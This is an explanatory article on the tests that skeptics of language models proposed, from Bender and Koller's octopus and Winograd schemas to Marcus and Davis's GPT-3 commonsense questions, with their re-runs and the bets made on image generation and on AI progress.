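# Tests proposed by language model skeptics and how models performed on them

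## What did skeptics say language models could not do, and why did they propose tests?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now write fluently enough that researchers disagree about whether they understand language and reason. Some researchers think they do, at least in part. Skeptics think the models lack at least one of these abilities and work by pattern matching, which means they answer by resemblance to training examples, without a rule or internal model that would also fit new cases. To show this, skeptics have proposed questions, puzzles and tasks that a system working this way should fail.

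### How a language model learns

Language models are trained on a very large body of text. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, lists books, blogs, fan fiction, technical reports and social media posts among the material. Software splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and feeds passages to the network, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly so that this token would get a higher probability another time. After a huge number of these steps, the network can continue almost any passage by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the end.

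This procedure does not reward truth as such. When the linguist Allyson Ettinger gave BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, the sentence "A robin is not a ___", its top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) recounts this result and cautions that guessing the next word differs from completing a true statement, so a bad answer may mean only that nobody has asked the model in the right way.

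Companies then train the model to follow instructions. They hire people to write dialogues and possible replies, as Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, notes in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). A reasoning model goes through one more stage, usually reinforcement learning, in which it learns to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, describes reasoning models as the latest attempt to rescue language models from their inherent limitations.

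Bender and Marcus, the two best-known skeptics, make different claims. Bender and her co-author Alexander Koller argue that no system trained on text alone can learn meaning. Marcus argues that making such systems bigger will not by itself produce reliable reasoning. Many people who proposed tests claimed only that the systems of the day lacked some particular ability, which does not require holding either view.

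### Meaning from text alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to bring about by speaking), and M contains every pair (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i. For example, someone who hears "Open the window!" recovers the speaker's wish to have an actual window opened. Under these definitions, a system that sees only text sees expressions without intents, and more text only adds expressions.

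In Bender and Koller's famous thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns from statistical patterns to predict B's replies, then cuts B off and answers in his place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends building plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A may well be content, since she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

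Bender and Koller meant this story to show what is missing from the octopus's data, but bloggers treated it as a test. Gwern Branwen gave several of the paper's prompts to GPT-3, the next and much larger model, and with some coaxing got reasonable-sounding advice about bears. Bender and Koller claim less about behavior than the story suggests. They say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they do not specify the test. A model's failure would support this claim, but no finite number of passes could refute it, because a more sensitive test that the model would fail might still exist. The strongest evidence against them would be a system trained only on text that could keep up an open conversation, about situations new to it, for as long as anyone cared to probe.

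Bender and Koller grant that if programs trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as programs trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding, which would let them keep that conclusion. Bender later gave performance even less weight. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that even flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This is close to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rulebooks to give perfect answers in Chinese without understanding them. In 2020, Bender and Koller had differed from Searle by predicting that the imitation would eventually fail.

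Bender and Koller made one definite prediction. They wrote in an appendix that GPT-2 could not do simple arithmetic and that, they would argue, no pure language model could. Branwen found that GPT-3 answered their arithmetic questions correctly. Bender and Koller can give up that prediction and keep their thesis, which makes the thesis hard to test with scores.

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and they exempt systems that receive anything more, such as photographs tied to text. Unit tests, which pair a program's input with its expected output, might also count as more, because a learner able to interpret them would have what the paper calls "partial grounding". Today's reasoning models learn from images, from people's judgments of their answers, and from code that a machine has run and checked, so the paper's argument does not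 seem to cover them. Bender still applies it, holding in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) that language models manipulate only form, but extending this claim to current systems requires a further argument.

Many people use the phrase "stochastic parrots" as shorthand for this skepticism, but the paper it comes from, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), was mainly about the energy use, financial cost and undocumented training data of ever larger models. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that two of the 2021 paper's authors, Bender and Margaret Mitchell, each published an update on it in 2026.

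### Scale and reliability

Marcus disputes the forecast that scale will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the full range of mental work. Many people in the industry inferred this from the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020. Under these laws, a model's prediction error falls as a power of its size, its data and its computing time, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same fraction.

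Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for Nautilus. He argued that better word prediction is not the same as comprehension, and that the scaling laws are observations that could stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and in GPT-3's continuation the person drinks it and dies. Marcus proposed a hybrid that uses neural networks to learn from data and symbol manipulation to handle rules. A rule such as x = y + 2 holds for any y, even one very different from the examples. He pointed to a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by three to one.

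A system that reasoned reliably about unfamiliar problems, with no symbolic parts and improved by scale alone, would be evidence against Marcus's view. Such a system is hard to find because companies no longer sell ones built that way. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) took the industry's turn to longer "reasoning" time as a sign that pure scaling had failed. He expected the new method to help mostly in mathematics and programming, where a machine can verify answers. After the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the agent's success vindicated him, because at its center he found a conventional program with 486 branch points, which he classed as symbolic AI.

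His reading is partly justified, because he had praised hybrids in 2022, with the Go program AlphaGo as an example, and so did not invent the category after the fact. But he defines it very broadly. Almost every commercial model runs inside ordinary software full of if-then rules, and if those rules are enough to make a system a hybrid, hardly any product could be evidence against his view. A fair test would have to compare the same model with and without the added parts.

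Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and he repeated that view on stage in 2026, according to the host's summary in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026). A model could reason dependably about juice and still fall well short of AGI, so that success would not disprove his forecast about scaling. Marcus has conceded that he did not anticipate in the essay how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work, but he maintains that most of the rest was right.

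### Missing abilities

Narrow claims are the easiest to test. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 had passed basic tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In one test, a character named Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, but she reads the label, and GPT-3 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. Heaven reports that GPT-3 answered incorrectly when Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, changed the story so that the bag was transparent or Sam could not read.

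Success by GPT-3 on a fresh batch of such stories would refute the claim that it could not track beliefs in them, and success by any later model would refute the claim that no language model can. Little else follows from such results. Failing Ullman's version does not confirm that text cannot teach meaning, nor does passing it show that scale is enough, yet people on both sides routinely cite these results as though they settled the larger disputes.

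### Why impressions were not enough

Skeptics wanted purpose-built tests because they distrusted common evidence such as conversations and benchmark scores. People grew attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, even though they knew it was a program, and Bender and Koller conclude that anyone who judges machine understanding has to be extra careful. BERT did surprisingly well on a benchmark for recognizing which reason supports an argument. But when Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao added items that negated part of the original, so that certain words no longer predicted the right choice, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

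To see what can go wrong, suppose someone writes this question to test whether a model can keep track of physical objects: "Mira drops a ring into an empty mug, turns the mug upside down over the rug, and carries the mug to the kitchen. Where is the ring?" The model answers "on the rug".

If the question and its answer had appeared on a web forum, the model may have reproduced the answer from its training data. This problem, called contamination, occurs when the training data contains test questions, answers or close copies of them. Developers can search for exact copies, but that search would miss a similar riddle about a coin and a teacup, which would help a model nearly as much. One way to check for this is to add a screw-on lid to Mira's mug in the riddle, so that the ring does go to the kitchen. A model that still answers "on the rug" has probably matched the old riddle.

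Even an entirely new question can have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test's author says it measures. A model might answer the question using a simple habit, such as naming whatever place the story mentions next to the words "upside down". Scoring errors also lower construct validity. A program that accepts only the words "on the rug" would mark "on the floor" wrong, even though the model had kept track of the ring. And one riddle covers very little of what people mean by keeping track of objects, even if its author keeps it secret.

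*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a worked example. They judge it a generally valid measure of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time, and they call for more care when people treat those scores as a measure of "logical reasoning".

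### What makes a test informative

We learn most from a test when its author has said beforehand what a pass would mean. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose the Winograd Schema Challenge (a set of pronoun puzzles meant to require common sense), what it would mean if a statistical learning system passed. "Then the WSC is not the test we thought it was," she replied. She was right about the puzzles, since other researchers later found flaws that made them easier than intended. But *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that, as a general policy, her answer would rule out any evidence at all.

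A test also needs a pass mark. People make mistakes and a right answer can be luck, so a single answer cannot show whether an ability is present. If Mira's ring comes in fifty versions, someone has to decide in advance whether forty correct answers are enough. Differences between results can also be due to chance, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

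Unpublished items are the main defense against contamination. The engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021, roughly when its training data ended, and none out of ten from after. Twenty problems is a small sample, and the newer ones could have been harder, but such a wide gap is hard to explain by difficulty alone. However, outsiders cannot check unpublished questions for mistakes. François Chollet's ARC-AGI addresses this by publishing some puzzles and keeping others private.

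Only 32.4% of the reviewed benchmarks included a human baseline. If ordinary people cannot solve the items either, a model's failure is little evidence that it lacks an ability they have. Equal scores also need careful interpretation. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Heaven that a model's test result "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human". A person who can work out where Mira's ring is can almost certainly do the same for a coin that falls from a teacup, but researchers have to check whether a model can.

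Last, both sides should agree on a judge before the results come in. A program can mark arithmetic, but whether a system has followed the plot of a film is a matter of opinion, and the person who predicted failure is a poor choice of judge. Betting money gives both sides a reason to settle this, and Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on ten such tasks.

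## What happened to the short questions written to expose language models?

Before they bet money, skeptics mostly wrote questions of a sentence or two and published the wrong answers that models gave. Within a few years, newer models usually answered the same questions correctly. The skeptics replied that a model can learn a published question but would still get new questions of the same kind wrong.

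### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the best-known set, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010. One of his items reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", and the program has to say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after a similar pair in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Most readers understand "it" without noticing the ambiguity, presumably because they know that a thing fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small. Levesque thought a machine would need the same knowledge. He offered the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation.

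Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* why they expected this design to defeat programs that rely on word statistics. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the noun closest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase in both versions and be right about only one, so over many pairs it will average 50%. The same goes for any clue that does not depend on the word that changes. The changing word could itself be a clue, so Levesque's rules excluded pairs in which a simple association with that word gives the answer. For example, a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" breaks the rules, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

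Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection, at about three an hour, and the version researchers usually report scores on has only 273 sentences. In one study of 143 schemas, people got 92.1% right.

The organizers ran the Winograd Schema Challenge as a contest only once, in 2016. Six programs entered. The qualifying round had 60 pronoun problems, which did not come in pairs, and the best program got 58% right. According to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organizers awarded no prizes and held no second round.

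Language models then improved quickly. GPT-2 got 70.7% of the 273 sentences right in 2019, and by November of that year RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, had reached 90.1%. RoBERTa had first been trained on problems from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online workers. Such training went against the idea of the challenge, whose organizers saw "no point in training an AI program to solve Winograd schemas specifically". But GPT-3 reached 88.3% in 2020 without it.

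Flaws in the questions explain only a little of this. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that simple word associations reveal the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people commonly write about repairing roofs but not trees. A program that got all 37 right by association and guessed at the rest would average about 57%.

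Contamination is harder to rule out, because most of the schemas had been on the web for years. But RoBERTa also scored 85.6% on a test made from unreleased schemas, so memorized answers cannot account for most of its success. GPT-3's case is less clear. It scored 77.7% on WinoGrande, about ten points below its score on the older, published sentences. It may have seen some of the older ones in training, but the gap could also be due to WinoGrande's filtering, which removed problems that simple classifiers found easy. When Elazar and colleagues (2021) corrected for lenient scoring, leftover clues and leaked answers, existing models' scores dropped significantly. They concentrated on models trained specially for the task, so their result does not cover GPT-3.

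Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern, concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine would have to do so too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in an email in February 2011, predicting that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. (Hofstadter has since changed his view of such systems.)

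Morgenstern had given much the same answer in 2015, before any system passed. By 2022 she and her co-authors had some separate evidence for it, because models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for the choice. They conceded that a language model able to solve these schemas might well solve new ones about other subjects. But they doubted whether a model that correctly identifies what "it" refers to in the trophy sentence could use the same fact about sizes in tasks the challenge never tested, such as planning how to load a container.

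### Prompts for GPT-2

Bender and Koller's questions to GPT-2 were much less systematic. They gave it the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations. Four gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a conversation between fictional characters. They also tried a longer version of the bear message, written as a story in which a survivalist starts to give advice, because GPT-2's developers had said it could do a task if the prompt looked like text in which the task would naturally come up. In one of the five continuations, the survivalist recommends strapping the sticks to your chest and running away. Bender and Koller inferred that GPT-2 had learned which activities people mention near bears and sticks, but not what the words mean. GPT-3 did much better on both kinds of prompt when Branwen tried them.

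Marcus published a longer list in January 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. He wrote the beginnings of passages whose continuations seemed obvious and let GPT-2 finish them. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus concluded that training on a huge amount of text had given GPT-2 only superficial and unreliable knowledge, and that it was time to invest in other approaches.

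### The GPT-3 questions of 2020

GPT-3 came out a few months later, and Marcus and Davis wrote new questions for it. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the questions for them. In August 2020 they published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, GPT-3 treated a drink of cranberry and grape juice as fatal. In another, the speaker has not yet picked up some clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asks "Where are my clothes?" GPT-3 replied "I have a lot of clothes."

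The six came from a list of 157 tests that Marcus and Davis published in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be difficult. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every question the game handled well, without recording how many. So GPT-3's 45% success rate is for questions that a similar system had already failed.

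Summers-Stay ran most of the questions twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. The two runs often gave different results. One of the six published failures is about a dining table wider than a doorway. In the first run the answer was to cut the door in half, but in the second it was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Another is about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. In the first run the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also marked as a success, but in the second the story turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The magazine article gave only the bad answer in each case.

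So GPT-3 had answered at least two of the six questions acceptably on another try. This fits Marcus and Davis's complaint that its performance was unreliable, but fits less well with their subtitle's claim that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

Marcus and Davis expected people to object that a better prompt would get a better answer, and they gave an example themselves. When they made the juice question multiple choice and explained first that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a serious problem for anyone relying on the answers, but one good answer to a fair wording is still some evidence that GPT-3 had picked up information about grape juice.

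### Alexander's re-run

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the old questions to a newer version of GPT-3, starting with nine that GPT-2 had failed. The newer model got five to seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. It correctly counted three trophies and said that the speaker from Hamburg spoke German. *My Bet*, his post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a cycle in which Marcus shows that a model fails at trivial tasks and says that they need real intelligence, a bigger model then does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

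Then he tried the six GPT-3 questions and counted four clear successes, one borderline answer and one failure. In two of the successes, the model answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's and had the legs taken off the dining table. The borderline answer was about a lawyer with a stained suit and a stylish bathing suit. The model still had him wear the bathing suit to court, though it added that this would not normally be appropriate. The failure was on a story in which Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. Marcus and Davis expected the story to end with Jack making Janet take it back, but the model wrote "He will like a bottom."

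Alexander also argued that some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable. Marcus had given GPT-2 the words "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" and expected "English". The newer GPT-3 completed the sentence with "Spanish". Alexander points out that Americans hardly ever tell each other in English that they speak English fluently, so a person who mentions being fluent in something probably means another language. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model's output was English. The prompt had a problem of construct validity, because it was supposed to test knowledge of what people speak in New Jersey, but the model's task was to predict what a person who wrote those words would write next.

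### Davis and Marcus's reply

Marcus answered the next day, and he and Davis returned to the subject in Communications of the ACM in early 2023. They rightly objected that six questions are too few, since a model that answers half of all such questions correctly would get four or more out of six about a third of the time. They also objected that Alexander had used only questions that the old model had failed, so he could find improvements but not anything that had got worse.

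To check, they ran their whole 2020 list again in June 2022 on a newer model. The share of right answers rose from 45% to 50%, the share of wrong answers fell from 45% to 40%, and 10% were borderline both times. The newer model gave fewer absurd answers, but it missed some questions that the old one had got right. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three more join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer model answered five.

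The full re-run is better evidence than Alexander's six questions, but still not very good. Five percentage points of 157 tests is about eight tests, and since the list contains near-duplicates, a change in how the model handled one or two stories could account for much of the difference. Marcus and Davis were also using the list to measure progress, which they had discouraged other researchers from doing. When a model's answers vary from one try to the next, it will tend to do better the second time on questions picked because it failed them, even if the model has not changed. That applies to the whole list, and much more to the six failures in the article.

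Neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of size, which Alexander credits in his title. Marcus identifies the newer model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. That training would make a model of any size more likely to treat "Where are my clothes?" as a question to answer.

### Do published questions get repaired one by one?

Davis and Marcus's other objection was contamination. They wrote that what they publish "often gets incorporated into the training", and perhaps into companies' internal tests, so a later success on the same wording shows very little. Developers could add the correct answers on purpose, or the model could take in the articles and the discussion of them along with the rest of the web. Marcus raised the first possibility in 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, but did not claim to know whether it had happened, since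 OpenAI kept its training data secret.

The clearest case that Davis and Marcus give is Kosinski's set of theory-of-mind stories, which came from famous experiments on children's understanding of false beliefs. Scientific articles have cited the two original papers more than 11,000 times, and at least seven articles in the English Wikipedia discuss the experiments. GPT-3 could describe them when asked. Davis and Marcus also cite a version of the story in which Mark moves Anne's bookmark while she is away. ChatGPT's answer missed that Anne would expect to find the bookmark where she had left it. It also said that she should start reading at the bookmark's new page, as if moving it had changed how much of the book she had read.

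The evidence from the six GPT-3 questions points more against the idea that OpenAI repaired published failures. Anyone doing so would probably have repaired all six, since they were in the same short article, yet the newer model did badly on two. It failed outright on the oldest, the story about Jack's top, which Marcus and Davis took from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Alexander had also tried a similar new example alongside each of the nine GPT-2 prompts to see whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and he reported that it had not. He does not list the new examples, so others cannot check them, but this was the right kind of test for contamination.

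### What each side expects of new questions

Marcus predicted that the failures would keep coming back in new forms. He accepted that models had become more likely to answer a given question correctly since GPT-2, but he saw "zero qualitative change", because they still had no internal model of how the world works. He offered to bet that he and Davis, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, though he accepted that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make the model fail.

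Alexander turned the bet down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he explained that he also expected them to find many problems, but he had predicted that the particular mistakes people were pointing out would mostly disappear in the next model or two.

These predictions do not conflict. Each model could avoid most of the last model's mistakes and still make new ones that a determined person can find in a day. If a model fails a fraction f of the questions that someone might think of, the chance of finding at least one failure in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Someone who tries 300 questions has a 95% chance of finding a failure in a model that fails only 1% of them, and is practically certain to find one in a model that fails half the time. Finding a failure is therefore weak evidence of how common failures are. A test could have settled a disagreement between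 Marcus and Alexander only if they had predicted different failure rates on a fixed set of new questions.

In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that each new GPT will avoid the blunders of the one before. Even if it did, he adds, that would not show that human language works like GPT or that such models are approaching AGI.

Much of the early evidence on new questions consists of single examples. In May 2022 a paper reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made GPT-3 much better at some kinds of problem. Davis added the phrase to a question about when a cow that had died the day before would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, reasoning that someone must first bury the cow and a new one must then be born. The answer is clearly wrong, but one example does not show how often GPT-3 made this kind of mistake.

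In 2022, Hofstadter and David Bender asked a model questions that made no sense. A good reply would have pointed this out. *The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023) tried something similar with enough items to measure performance. It gave three models 1,768 two-word phrases and asked them to distinguish those that people had rated as meaningful, like "baby boy", from those rated as nonsense, like "goat sky". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 0.59, Google's Bard 0.60, and GPT-4 0.81. On the phrases that people agreed about most, GPT-4 reached 0.90. It did better than the others almost entirely because it recognized nonsense, which GPT-3.5 tended to accept as meaningful.

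The results partly support both sides. GPT-4 still did worse than people at a task they find effortless. But it had improved a great deal on a large set of phrases, and correcting published mistakes one at a time seems unlikely to explain that improvement.

Riccardi and Desai tested these models in April 2023, before reasoning models existed, so their scores don't show how often current models fail new questions of this kind. Better evidence on later models comes from researchers who systematically altered familiar puzzles and counted the errors. Davis also wrote another 60 Winograd schemas in 2015 and, as of the 2022 survey, had never published them. Comparing a model's score on those with its score on the 273 published sentences would be a more direct test of how much publication helps, although with only 60 unpublished items, a gap of less than about nine points could easily be chance.

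## Which bets about AI abilities have been settled, and who won?

In 2022 and early 2023, people made three well-known bets on what AI would be able to do by a fixed date. The side that expected less of AI has conceded two of them. The third, about economics exams, runs until 2029, though the skeptic who made it soon wrote that he would probably lose. Of the three, only the bet about pictures directly concerned whether AI systems understand what people ask for.

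### Alexander and Vitor on pictures

In 2022 Scott Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The pictures usually contained the right things but combined them wrongly. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, one picture showed a creature that was half human and half raven. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor replied that such programs failed because they had no internal model of the world, and called the problem "AI-complete", which means about as hard as building a general AI.

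They bet $100 on it that June. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander's account of the result, gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator of the time, which Alexander would choose, and generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, at least one picture was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement.

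DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. One asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and another for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Like Winograd schemas, these prompts were hard for a program that relies on what usually goes together. Lipstick usually goes with people, and DALL-E 2 tended to put it on the astronaut instead of the fox.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. Many readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge labels data for AI developers, had his staff check the pictures, and they accepted only one. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the red basketball looked orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. About two and a half years into the bet, a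 LessWrong reader gave Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. In 2025, Alexander looked back at Imagen 3 pictures from December 2024 and gave them only three.

On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

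Vitor conceded in a comment under Alexander's post. He wrote that the examples had been a bit too easy, and that he had been too pessimistic but not by a lot, since he would have won a two-year bet. He is probably right about the two-year bet, but his original claim that the task was AI-complete was wrong, because GPT-4o drew these five scenes and is not a general AI. Vitor still thought a real solution was far off. He described asking Claude to add a small feature to a script and getting back a broken script about half as long.

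He also complained that Alexander had declared victory in 2022 without asking him, and that he had never agreed to let robots replace people in the pictures, though Alexander claimed he had. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that he had slightly changed the terms and behaved badly.

The terms were also generous to Alexander because three correct pictures out of fifty could win the bet. A generator that got only one picture in fifteen right would have had about an even chance of winning. A narrow win would therefore have been little evidence of reliability, and Marcus usually complains that models are unreliable. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required.

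### Comprehension or drawing?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the specifics of the bet, but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, which he describes as roughly the ability to understand or build wholes in terms of their parts. Five prompts are a very small sample of what a person can describe. In a comment to Alexander, Marcus said that models had only "kinda sorta" met his own "slightly harder image challenges". He had reviewed some of these challenges shortly before in *Image generation*, and concluded that the "deep language understanding" Google had promised three years earlier had not arrived.

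Another commenter then tried versions of Marcus's challenges on ChatGPT. It correctly drew a stack of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, but made many mistakes with a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that shows 3:20. The commenter argued that these mistakes came from drawing, not comprehension. Image generators nearly always draw clock hands at about ten past ten, whatever time the prompt gives. When the commenter asked ChatGPT for code to draw a watch showing 3:20, the hands were still wrong but no longer at ten past ten. Claude's code was almost perfect. The commenter took these results as evidence that the models understood the time.

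Marcus had argued the reverse in *Horse rides astronaut* in 2022. He noted that some people had gotten Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by rewording the prompt. Since Imagen could draw the scene, he blamed the connection between language and images. The commenter reasons the same way, but shows that the language side can work and blames the drawing.

The commenter may well be right about clocks, but the best result came from Claude, a different model from the one that drew the faulty pictures, and a few tries on one kind of object cannot show that all the remaining errors are of this sort. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* shows how hard it is to separate failures of comprehension from failures of drawing. This 2025 rerun repeated some older tests, including one of Marcus's from 2022. ChatGPT could now draw a violin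 with strings but no bridge, which it had failed to do in all three attempts in November 2024. It still failed on a coffee cup with many holes, which it drew full of coffee. When the tester objected, ChatGPT agreed that such a cup would leak. Because the tester had already explained the problem, this agreement doesn't establish that ChatGPT understood the cup and merely couldn't draw it.

Alexander asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. The result was not quite right. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admits he cannot prove the comparison. He thinks understanding is just matching deeper patterns, so he expects such limits to recede as models improve. Marcus thinks that understanding an unusual phrase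 takes more than statistical matching. To choose between these views, researchers would need to add objects and relations to the prompt one at a time and measure how quickly accuracy falls for both people and models.

Marcus also suspected training data contamination, since the five prompts had been public for three years. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. One skeptical reader had suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the picture convincing. The results on new prompts are good evidence that GPT-4o had not simply memorized the five scenes, though nobody counted its successes on a larger set.

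### Barnett and Besiroglu on the pace of progress

Two months before the picture bet, a LessWrong post put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who follow trends in AI, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they offered to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by a fixed date.

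Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 that at least two of the events would happen by January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the same outcome by January 1, 2030. Barnett later reviewed each event and found he had chosen most of them badly.

| Event | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| A model scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions | Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
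| A lab trains one model with over 10³⁰ calculations, or with $1 billion of computing at market prices | Computing was doubling every six months, so another 3.5 years of the trend would be enough |
| A model scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| A model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer | Wrong programs could pass all the tests |
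| A model wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was perhaps easier than a former contestant had suggested |
| A robot washes, unloads and stacks dishes reliably at close to human speed | He still thought this prediction was right |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was low |

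He misjudged the MATH benchmark, for example, because he relied on other people's descriptions of the problems as difficult and on a best previous score of only 6.9%. After a new model did far better, he downloaded the problems and saw how simple many of them were. He also realized that the old score came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then.

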